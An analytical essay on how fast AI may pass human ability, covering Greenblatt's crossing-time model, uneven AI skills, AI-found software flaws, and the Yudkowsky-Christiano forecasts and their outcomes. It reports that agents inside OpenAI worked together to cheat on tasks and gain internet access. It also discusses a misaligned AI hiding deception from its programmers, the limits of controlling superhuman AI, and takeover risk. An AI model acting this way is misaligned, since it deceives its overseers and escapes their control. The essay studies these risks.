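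Shlegeris didn't accept the last point. He argued that someone who expects an invasion but doesn't know on which coast shouldn't describe it as an invasion of the east coast, even if they would recommend a larger army either way. He was right. MIRI may have good reasons to think that three years would not help, but readers can only judge those reasons if they know the three years are possible.

By March 2026 MIRI had replaced the disputed sentence with the narrower claim about top professionals in board games and protein structure prediction. Comparing AI with top professionals is close to the standard Greenblatt called cherry-picked for Go, though it is less arbitrary for research. MIRI did not adopt the phrase about a handful of years. It still expects AI with human-level generality to lead "quickly" to superintelligence, and still warns that people will have little time to learn from weaker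 systems. The critics had objected to that warning because it assumes a fast takeoff.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the crossing time

A few years is only a guess without an estimate of how fast AI moves through the human range. Greenblatt attempted such an estimate in June 2025 in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. Effective compute combines computing power with better methods, so a new training method that gives the same improvement as ten times more computing power counts as a tenfold increase.

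He measured ability in standard deviations, assuming that skill within a profession follows a bell curve. A person one standard deviation above the median is better than 84% of the profession, and a person two above is better than about 98%. In a profession of two million people, the best is about five above the median. Greenblatt estimated that a tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI by slightly more than one standard deviation, and used 1.2 in his model, with what he called huge error bars. He also estimated that effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, which is about 1.2 tenfold increases. The time AI takes to go from the median professional to the best is then

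years = 5 / (standard deviations per tenfold increase × tenfold increases per year)

Setting both numbers in the denominator to 1.2 gives about three and a half years. Using one standard deviation per tenfold increase instead gives a little over four. The full human range starts with beginners, so crossing all of it would take longer.

Most of his evidence comes from tests that people also take. GPT-4 used perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5. It scored about 1.2 standard deviations higher on the American law school admission test and 1.9 higher on a calculus exam, but only 0.5 higher on a general college admission test. OpenAI's later reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each scored about one standard deviation higher than the one before in programming and mathematics contests, and OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the computing power of o1. The two sets of results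 agree, which is encouraging, but exams and contests, unlike research, have short questions with known answers.

Other comparisons point to much faster progress. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by self-play, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to better than the best. By hour 40, it had used less than three times as much computing power as it had by hour 15. The comparison may exaggerate the speed, because programs can improve unusually fast late in a run.

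The other comparison uses human brains. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger, or about 12% by volume, have IQs about 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 20 steps of 12%, which suggests a gain of six standard deviations in IQ. Greenblatt considered several corrections that reduce this figure. The calculation also extends a weak correlation far beyond the range of brain sizes in which it was measured.

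| Basis of the estimate | Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Years from median to best professional |
|---|---|---|
| Exams and contests | 1 to 1.2 | 3.5 to 4.2 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 | 1.0 to 2.1 |
| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 0.7 to 2.1 |

Greenblatt gives most weight to the exams and contests. But he has also said he can easily imagine the gain rising to between four and six standard deviations once AI reaches human-level generality. AI would then cross the human range in months, or maybe weeks. With those gains, crossing the range would take 8 to 12 months at the current growth of effective compute, so crossing it in weeks would also require effective compute to grow much faster.

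The last part of the range matters most for research, and the Redwood Research model may have AI crossing it too quickly. Someone four standard deviations above the median ranks about 63rd among two million people. On the main estimate, AI would go from there to first place in about eight months. Greenblatt also considered a model in which each tenfold increase moves AI up the rankings by a factor of 20, so that the thousandth best becomes the fiftieth best. In that model, the same climb would take about 14 months. He suspects that the ranking model is more accurate near the top, because AI has historically taken a long time to cross that part of the range, but too slow beyond it.

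These figures assume that progress continues at its ordinary pace, and Greenblatt doesn't expect it to. His median forecast for the first year after AI takes over all AI research at a company is six tenfold increases, or about five years of ordinary progress. AI that began the year half a standard deviation below the best human AI researchers would end it more than six above them. He thinks people might just barely be able to control AI four standard deviations above the human range, if they limited its speed and numbers and did a great deal of checking. If progress were steady through that year, AI would go from half a standard deviation below the best researchers to four above in about seven and a half months, compared with about three years at the ordinary pace. By Greenblatt's numbers, then, the length of a near-human period depends in large part on whether companies use AI to speed up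 AI research as soon as they can.

The model also treats each profession as a single ability. Greenblatt warns that when AI matches the top experts in a profession overall, it may already be far better than them at some parts of the job. If average ability takes three years to cross the human range, some skills could have crossed it long before, while others have barely entered it.

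## The view that AI abilities are too uneven for a single human-level stage

If AI crosses the human range in different skills years apart, there may never be a date on which AI as a whole is at human level. Several writers accept this, and agree with MIRI that AI has a strange mix of skills, but they don't think the mix means AI will pass people suddenly. They think AI's profile is jagged, with some abilities far above human level and others below it, and may stay that way for a long time while AI improves.

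The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), using a language model greatly improved the consultants' work on tasks within the model's abilities but harmed their work on an equally hard task outside those abilities. A task's difficulty for people was a poor guide to its difficulty for AI.

### Mollick, Toner and Mitchell

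Ethan Mollick, who ran that experiment with colleagues, thinks AI may become extremely capable without ever covering everything people do. In *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing, he considered the opposing view that AI will keep improving while human ability stays the same, until even AI's weakest skills surpass ours. He replied that one weak skill can block a whole job. In one study, GPT-4.1 took two days to redo twelve medical reviews, work that would have taken people about twelve years, and was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so the job still needed a person.

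Mollick expects AI to progress in sudden jumps. Companies concentrate on whatever weakness is holding their systems back, and when they fix it, everything that depended on it improves at once. For example, AI became much better at making slides once it could draw good pictures with readable text. He says that after each jump so far, there has still been other work that people have to do.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, focuses more on the order in which AI gains its skills. In an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, she argued that AI might keep improving while still failing in important ways. She said AI could still eventually beat people at everything, and cause great disruption before then. She objected to forecasts that follow a trend to its end and skip what happens on the way, such as a straight-line chart from GPT-2 as a preschooler to an automated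 AI researcher.

Toner has since proposed dropping the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a human. Some serious people say it has already arrived and others say it is ten years away, because different definitions are met at different times. She would rather refer to specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that anyone can measure the profile properly. People who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, but Mitchell argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that this doesn't hold for AI. She cites researchers at Apple who added irrelevant remarks to simple arithmetic problems, for example that five of the kiwis somebody picked were rather small. Every model they tested in 2025 did substantially worse. Models have changed a lot since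 then, so old failures need retesting before anyone relies on them. Mitchell also argues more generally that a job requires people to connect tasks and adapt to changes, which benchmarks seldom measure.

Mollick and Toner mostly accept that AI's strengths are real and ask how long its weaknesses will last. Mitchell thinks the strengths may be narrower than they appear from test scores. If she is right, an AI could pass every available test of research skill and still be unable to do a researcher's job. People might then think a near-human period had begun when it hadn't.

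### Why the profile is uneven

Training data explain part of it. Language models are strongest in general knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, where text is plentiful.

Further training strengthens skills that have a checkable reward. A program can verify mathematical answers or run code millions of times without human input. Toner contrasts these tasks with business strategy, where the result may not be known for years, and with planning a child's summer around several camps, friends' plans and reviews. The planning isn't intellectually hard, but it is difficult to write a program that scores the plan.

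A person who joins a laboratory knows much more about its work after a month, but a language model doesn't permanently learn from the tasks it does. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) called this memory gap perhaps the most significant bottleneck. Companies work around it by giving models very long inputs, such as a whole codebase, but they argued that this was expensive and would not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

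Companies also choose which abilities to improve. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed how models differ apart from overall ability. The largest remaining difference was between models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and models with the opposite pattern. The five models at the agent end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. This pattern was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents.

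Toner also attributes some of the unevenness to the work more than to the AI. A colleague of hers manages grants using several awkward websites, partly outdated documents and her knowledge of whom to ask for an exception, and nobody can paste all of that into a chatbot. Some work has opponents who try to make the AI fail, and some is physical. Alignment research mostly avoids these last two obstacles, but it lacks a checkable reward, which is a serious obstacle.

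### Ten skills that arrive at different times

Coey (2026) warns in *On Jaggedness* that people who judge an AI with very uneven abilities by its worst skill may think they are being cautious, but will be the last to notice that it is far beyond human level on average.

How far beyond it is when its worst skill reaches human level depends on whether skills tend to arrive together. Suppose AI enters the human range in each of ten skills at a date drawn from the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of three years. If the dates have a correlation of ρ, a share ρ of their variance comes from something common to all ten, such as faster growth in computing power. That common part moves every date by the same amount and leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so only the remaining 1 − ρ contributes to the spread. The first and last of ten independent draws from a bell curve are 3.08 standard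 deviations apart on average, which gives

average spread = 3.08 × 3 years × √(1 − ρ)

The table below also assumes that AI takes four years to cross each range, about as long as Greenblatt expects it to take to get from the level of the median professional to that of the best.

| Correlation between entry dates | Average spread | Average time by which the other nine skills precede the last | Chance that AI is ever within all ten ranges at once |
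|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 years | 5.1 years | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 6.5 years | 3.6 years | 5% |
| 0.9 | 2.9 years | 1.6 years | 92% |

If the dates at which AI reaches human level in ten skills are independent, AI has on average already passed the best human at five or six of them when it reaches a beginner's level at the last. A stage at which all ten are at human level almost never occurs. The transition is still gradual, taking about 13 years from when AI reaches a beginner's level at the first skill to when it passes the best human at the last. With a correlation of 0.9 between the dates, the transition takes only about seven years, but AI is at human level in all ten skills for a little over a year of that time. The absence of a common human-level stage is therefore no evidence of a fast takeoff, and in this example the slower transition is the one without such a stage.

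The calculation treats every skill as equally likely to come first. If some skills have a known head start, as arithmetic did, the spread is wider, and correlation between skills does not remove the extra spread.

### Scoring models one ability at a time

Hendrycks and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure an AI's whole profile of abilities. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results, and adapted tests for each. They scored two models, with each ability counting for 10% of the total and 100% meaning that a model matches a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

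| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in about two years, but three of the ten abilities didn't improve. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores, because strength in one ability can then hide the complete absence of another. Both models would get zero if the ten scores were multiplied and the tenth root taken instead. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a total can mislead, and recommend reporting the whole profile.

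The scale also stops at human level. GPT-5 gets 10 for mathematics whether it is slightly or vastly better than an educated adult, so the test measures how far AI falls short of human level but not how far it exceeds it. Both models are now old. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better when working as an agent, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100% on every ability.

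In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) proposed a jaggedness index that accounts for abilities both above and below the human average. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. They limit the result to between -3 and 3 so that one extreme skill doesn't dominate. The index is the standard deviation of these results, so it is zero for a model that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them on every task.

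Morris and colleagues use two tasks only to illustrate their index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 above and 0.47 above, which lowered the index to 0.91. The profile became more even because the weaker skill improved faster. Coey, by contrast, thinks the gap between AI's best and worst skills is still growing, which two tasks can't confirm or refute. Because the index caps advantages at three standard deviations, it will be zero once AI is at least that far above people at every task, however unequal its real advantages are.

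*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a successor from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each of ten faculties, including attention, metacognition and social cognition, it would report the percentage of people a system beats. The paper shows profiles only for hypothetical systems. It also says existing benchmarks leave large gaps in several of the faculties, so nobody yet has a full profile of a current model against a proper human sample.

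### Whether one general ability explains the scores

Researchers have also studied whether models that do well on one benchmark do well on others. They collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and look for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If that one sum accounts for nearly all the variation, models differ mainly in one general ability.

Two early studies had different results. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests. Recent studies of standard benchmarks mostly support a strong general factor. It explained 75% of the variance among 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation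 of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which also found up to two smaller factors. A general factor typically explains 40 to 60% of the variance in human test results.

Epoch AI's figure is lower, about half. But it also found that a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another almost as well when the two cover different subjects as when they cover the same one. The median correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category.

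Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost anything, which makes all skills look closely connected. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) therefore splits the models by period. The general factor explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released since September 2024, when companies began selling models trained to reason at length. This decline is at best suggestive, because the later group has just four models. With four models there can be at most three factors, so the largest has to explain at least a third of the variance whatever the models are like.

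The general factor is also weaker on less familiar tests. In *CogBattery* (2026), which gave models tasks from human cognitive testing, the first factor explained 39% of the variance in scores. *DEPART* (2026) compared models on reasoning benchmarks in many languages. A typical model's overall strength was about 6 points from the average, but its score on a given benchmark was typically about 12 points from what that strength would predict.

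Even a perfect general factor would not make the spread small. All these methods use only the differences between models, not how the models compare with people. Suppose AI passed people at one skill in 2023 and will pass them at another in 2030, while every new model improves at both together. One factor would explain all the variation, yet the two skills would reach human level seven years apart. The studies are better evidence that AI's weak skills will keep improving along with its strong ones than that both will reach human level at about the same time.

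Even that may be unreliable, depending on why the scores move together. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability raises every skill, from a "contingent" one, in which companies pay separately for each improvement because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but if the contingent explanation is right, skills that few customers ask for, which might include alignment research, could fall behind.

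### Software flaws as a dangerous skill that came early

Bootstrapping requires AI's research skills to arrive before its dangerous ones get out of hand. In 2026, AI's ability to find security flaws in software had large effects. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that people had published more than 100,000 flaws that year by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to people searching with AI. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* that flaws AI finds are also more likely than others to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. It fits Toner's account that this skill arrived early, since a program can often confirm a flaw automatically, for instance by making the software crash.

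Repairs have been much slower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses AI to look for flaws in other people's software. Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings by early November and marked 217 as fixed. About 1,650 were duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. By the end of the month, Anthropic had identified 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629, only about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

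Much of the delay may come from people, because maintainers have to check each report, agree on a change and release it. These figures therefore don't show that AI is bad at repairing software. They also don't show that AI finds flaws better than the best human experts, because a very large number of merely competent searchers could produce the same surge.

Attackers have also used only a small part of what AI has found. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported in July that AI had so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them. VulnCheck puts the exploited share of all flaws at a steady 1.4%, but because the total has doubled, about twice as many flaws are being exploited. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google's narrower count of exploited flaws also rose, from 127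 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or about two-thirds more per month.

The surge is therefore good evidence that AI can become powerful at one part of hacking before it can do a whole job in security or research. It is much weaker evidence that dangerous skills in general come first. No comparable count exists for manipulation or alignment research.

### Two conclusions people draw from unevenness

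Pessimists conclude from this unevenness that nobody will ever have a human-level AI researcher. The first AI able to do the whole job would already be largely superhuman, perhaps at hacking as well, and people would have to trust it from its first day. This argument doesn't require AI to pass quickly through the human range in any single skill.

The other conclusion is that AIs that can usefully do part of a researcher's work exist long before that. Coey models a project as a series of steps that must all succeed. Suppose there are ten steps, and a person succeeds at each 90% of the time and so completes 35% of projects. An AI that succeeds 99% of the time at eight steps but only 30% at the other two completes 8%, so it would be a poor replacement for the person. But if the AI does the eight steps it is good at and the person does the other two, together they complete 75%.

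The arrangement works only if people can separate the steps and know which ones to keep. Coey notes that the tasks in some messy jobs can only be handed over together, and a bundle that mixes the tasks AI does best with those it does worst may not be worth handing over. People who keep two of the ten steps also limit the speed of the work, for the same reason that Leike wanted at least 99% of tasks automated.

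Both conclusions can be true of the same AI, but they lead to different advice. Someone who expects only the complete researcher to matter might wait for better AI before trying to automate safety work. Toner argues instead that people should push AI safety research as hard as they can now, so that it becomes one of the skills in which AI is ahead. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* likewise argues that learning which changes will come first should alter people's priorities. It argues that preparing to automate safety research is especially important if AI begins to speed up its own development while the world's institutions are still much like today's.

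## What the two sides predicted in 2021 and what happened

Between September and November 2021, MIRI researchers argued about the future of AI with outside critics in online chats, and MIRI published the logs almost unedited. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent several weeks debating how sudden the arrival of powerful AI would be. They and another participant, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, made forecasts that people can now check.

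According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought that language models such as GPT-3 were already an early form of human-level AI. He expected developers to scale them up steadily over the coming decades, with gradual and predictable effects. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build human-level AI, that its arrival would probably surprise people, and that it would soon be able to save or destroy the world.

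Ordinary events can count against Christiano's view much more easily than against Yudkowsky's. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything to do with AI. Yudkowsky thought most of the future was hard to predict, and his firmest expectations were about the very end. Christiano complained that this view was compatible with anything that might happen before then, and that Yudkowsky still counted surprises such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program to beat a champion, as evidence for it. They also disagreed about how surprising AlphaGo was.

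### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky accepted Christiano's premise that a slightly worse AI would come before an incredibly intelligent one, but he denied that the worse AI would change the world almost as much. He argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology might have less than 10% of the effect. For example, nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions.

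He also compared AI to nuclear fission, as he and Soares did again in 2025. His example was the first reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Before the pile that could sustain a chain reaction, there was one that almost could, but it came only an hour earlier. If each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones, and *k* is below 1, a single neutron leads in the end to

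1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

neutrons, counting itself. That is 20 neutrons when *k* is 0.95 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. At 1.001, the other figure Yudkowsky used, the sum has no limit and the reaction runs away.

The formula also supports Christiano's view. The total rises well before the threshold, and one divided by the total falls steadily to zero as *k* approaches 1. The Chicago physicists measured this value to predict roughly when the pile would become critical. So the analogy shows that an effect can change suddenly, but not that the change must come without warning. But nobody has agreed on what to measure for AI. When Christiano proposed comparing the rate of AI progress in different years, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?"

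Christiano proposed measuring how well AI performs useful tasks. For a game, the measure could be the AI's rating. For almost any task, it could be the computing power needed to reach a fixed standard, or the quality of the work for a fixed budget. He wanted to measure AI research the same way, by how fast AI could advance it without human input. He expected this ability to improve continuously, so that AI would be about as fast as human researchers when it overtook them. He saw no reason for it to stay far behind them and then jump to a thousand times their speed.

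He named one exception. If people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or weren't able to, and then changed their minds, he thought a fast takeoff was very likely, because the unused ability would have built up.

Yudkowsky also objected that an AI's behaviour could change all at once even if its ability to deceive improved smoothly, a problem that better measurement doesn't remove. A misaligned AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its programmers has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. A slightly better AI that can hide everything has no such reason to wait. People would then need to test for the ability to deceive, since they would learn little from an AI's good behaviour.

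### Two hours or two years

Yudkowsky's and Christiano's estimates of how long the transition would take overlapped. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who joined the conversation, recalled Yudkowsky saying earlier that going from subhuman to superhuman AI could take two hours if AI was already rapidly improving itself when it crossed the gap, or a couple of years if progress was more like scaling up AlphaGo. She said Christiano thought two years likely and ruled out two hours, while Yudkowsky thought anything from two hours to two years was possible. Christiano agreed that he was basically at "no way" on two hours.

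Christiano argued that AIs that improved themselves slowly would come before ones that did so quickly. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to turn itself into a superintelligence in two hours would come after one that needed two years, but they disagreed on how long after. Christiano expected a gap of years, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would clearly be more than two years.

Christiano guessed that the time an AI would need to finish a task might halve every year. Two years is 8,766 times as long as two hours, or about 13 halvings. An AI that needed two hours would therefore arrive about 13 years after one that needed two years, long after the slower AI had finished. The faster AI could finish first only if the time needed halved more often than about every eight weeks. Christiano expected the time to fall smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected it to fall suddenly from infinity to something short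 at some threshold.

Yudkowsky could also imagine, though he didn't predict, a very weird period of three months or two years with "strange half-genius systems running around", after which he still expected everyone to die. Such a period would come close to one in which AI is near human level overall, but well above it at some tasks and well below it at others. He didn't think these systems would do much for the economy, because regulators and other gatekeepers would stop them from doing things like building houses.

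Yudkowsky gave a similar range for how long AGI would take to spread. He told Ngo that, in the best case, only a few groups would have AGI for between three months and two years. During that time they could choose not to scale it up to a lethal level, but afterward too many others would have it. AI could be far beyond human level for that whole period, so the range can't be used as his estimate of how long AI would stay near human level.

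### Ngo's forecast

Ngo had noticed that AI kept solving famous problems without the general intelligence people had expected them to require. The programs that mastered chess, Go and the video game StarCraft were useless for almost anything else. He expected the pattern to continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research.

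Yudkowsky disagreed with less of this than Ngo had assumed. He was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before the world ended. He told Ngo that an AI might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining a huge number of shallow patterns. He objected to extending this to tasks such as designing molecular machines, which he considered a different and much more dangerous kind of problem.

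Yudkowsky also considered alignment research a dangerous task to give an AI. Ngo suggested using AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans could. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, two of the areas where he least wanted a powerful system to work. He thought that proving a theorem had no significant overlap with alignment research.

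Five years later, Ngo's forecast has done best in mathematics. A proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, though Yudkowsky had allowed for this, so it isn't evidence against him. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) acknowledge in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents learned to automate software tasks that take hours. But OpenAI's automated research intern still works under human direction, and AI is not yet superhuman at many whole white-collar jobs, so that part of the forecast is still unresolved.

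Ngo predicted less accurately what kind of AI would do these things. He thought AI could become significantly more intelligent than humans while being significantly less "agentic", meaning less inclined to pursue goals in the world. The programs that write code in 2026 are agents, and companies build them on the same general models that hold conversations. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe groups of agents inside OpenAI working together that summer to cheat on tasks and get internet access. By then AI could do much of what Ngo listed, but it lacked the narrowness he had hoped would make it safe.

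Yudkowsky suspected that making models like GPT-3 bigger would not by itself produce a true AGI. Companies have since added a great deal of training with checkable rewards, so nobody has tested whether scaling alone would be enough.

### The bet on Olympiad gold

The clearest forecast from the debate concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school students attempt six problems over two days. Under the terms in Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could earn a gold medal under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and Christiano used 16% to score his forecast. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He usually counted problem 6 as the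 hardest, but used problem 3 instead when problem 6 was of a kind that is easier for machines.

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility rather than money. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and it happens, their surprise is log₂(1/*p*) bits, so halving the probability adds one bit. Yudkowsky had given a gold twice the probability Christiano had, so if it happened he would gain one bit over Christiano, enough for someone who had trusted them equally to trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Without a gold, Christiano would gain only an eighth of a bit over Yudkowsky.

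Yudkowsky won when OpenAI and Google both reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result. But other people were much less surprised than either of them.

| Forecast of gold by 2025 | Probability | Surprise when it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 bits |
| A commenter on the bet | 30% | 1.7 bits |
| An early price on a prediction market | 40% | 1.3 bits |

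Yudkowsky deserves credit for a more accurate forecast than Christiano's, though he too thought the event unlikely. The market's forecast was more accurate than either, and its lead over Yudkowsky was larger than his lead over Christiano.

Christiano was right about the hardest problem, partly because of his rule for choosing it. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, though it took up to three days on some problems, far beyond the time limits. But problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), so the rule picked problem 3, which the system failed to solve. In 2025 both gold-medal systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth. A former Olympiad contestant had warned in the comments that gold would be much easier for a machine than the hardest problem, and that Christiano's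 two probabilities were too close together.

What the gold medal is evidence for is less obvious. Christiano had written down in advance how he would respond to losing:

- His chance of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%.
- His chance of a fast takeoff would rise from 30% to about 50%.

The first change doubles the odds, and the second multiplies them by 2.3. So he would have taken a gold medal as about equally strong evidence that powerful AI would arrive early and that it would arrive abruptly. A win would have pointed to an abrupt arrival by suggesting that progress depends heavily on when people decide to make an effort, rather than on models gradually getting bigger.

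But he also listed reasons not to read too much into it. He had never worked on theorem-proving and had hardly any trend to extrapolate from. Few people had invested in the field, so even a large jump would not contradict his view that progress is smooth where investment is heavy. He said he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

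AI's progress to gold doesn't look abrupt. It reached silver-medal standard in 2024, though it worked slowly, and gold in 2025. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced full marks. Each step took about a year, which is fast compared with chess, but anyone following the results had time to see gold coming. The bet's outcome is good evidence that Christiano expected mathematical ability to arrive later than it did, but weak evidence that he was wrong about how smoothly ability improves.

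### Language models in the economy

The two men also disagreed about whether AI would be useful before it was dangerous. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had very few applications because it was not quite right and not quite complete. He compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations, which he called "economically almost worthless". Christiano thought the bigger problem was that GPT-3 was still really dumb, and that its successors would become more useful as they got smarter. He expected bad coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large speed-up in programming well before any catastrophe.

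Christiano was right about this. Many people now use language models even though the models still make mistakes, and coding assistants improved through many versions that people paid for. Cotra was also right when she said in 2021 that large gains were possible in lightly regulated industries such as software, even if nobody allowed AI to build houses.

Christiano's numbers were much too low, however. He thought Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, might start at under $10 million a year in value and then double every year, which would bring it to less than $160 million after four years. Anthropic said that its coding agent, Claude Code, reached an annual rate of $1 billion in revenue in November 2025, six months after its public release. Yudkowsky had thought he might be persuaded to bet on "literally anything else" but Christiano's curve, and he would have won. But he would also have won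 if coding models had made no progress for five years, so he would have deserved little credit for foresight.

Christiano expected competition to shrink large advantages. He predicted that Nvidia, whose chips train most AI models, would fall behind other companies that profit from AI, because its rivals would force it to cut its prices. By 2025 Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world. This supports Yudkowsky's view that one company can keep a long lead even in a field that everyone knows is profitable, though it doesn't show that a leading AI developer could do the same.

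A more important part of Christiano's view has held up so far. When Yudkowsky asked, Christiano agreed that his view depended on world-changing AI coming from the mainstream of the field, rather than from an obscure area where a small team could get far ahead. He said that whatever led to such AI would have more people working on it than language models had in 2021. The strongest systems of 2026 came from language models, which were by then the most crowded part of the field. Yudkowsky had also allowed for this possibility, but thought it less typical of how technology develops.

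It is too early to judge either man's forecast for the whole economy. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual rate until everyone suddenly died. Growth has stayed near its usual rate so far, which is consistent with both views, because the acceleration Christiano predicted may still come. In a November 2026 interview, Patel raised a related puzzle with Christiano: METR, which tests AI models, had found that AI progress had doubled, yet revenue growth was slowing.

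Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, thinks this gap between ability and effect now explains much of the disagreement about the danger. Even people who are not very worried often expect AGI within five or ten years, but she suspects that they expect it to take much longer to transform the world. She suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials and robots. If AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields in 2028, her test would measure how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each later calendar year brought. Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on a test this concrete, and nobody can apply hers yet.

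### Christiano's warning in November 2026

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he had long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff and now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon.

He went further in a series of lectures in Toronto in November. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and said that part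 of the risk lay in the next six to twelve months.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went at full speed without precautions. In 2022 he had given only a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040.

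Most of that change concerns timing. Someone who believes that AI improves smoothly can still be alarmed when it reaches a dangerous level sooner than expected. Christiano told his audience in Toronto that the past three to six months had brought roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something really bad. A believer in gradual progress would expect such warnings, but Yudkowsky had doubted that people could count on them.

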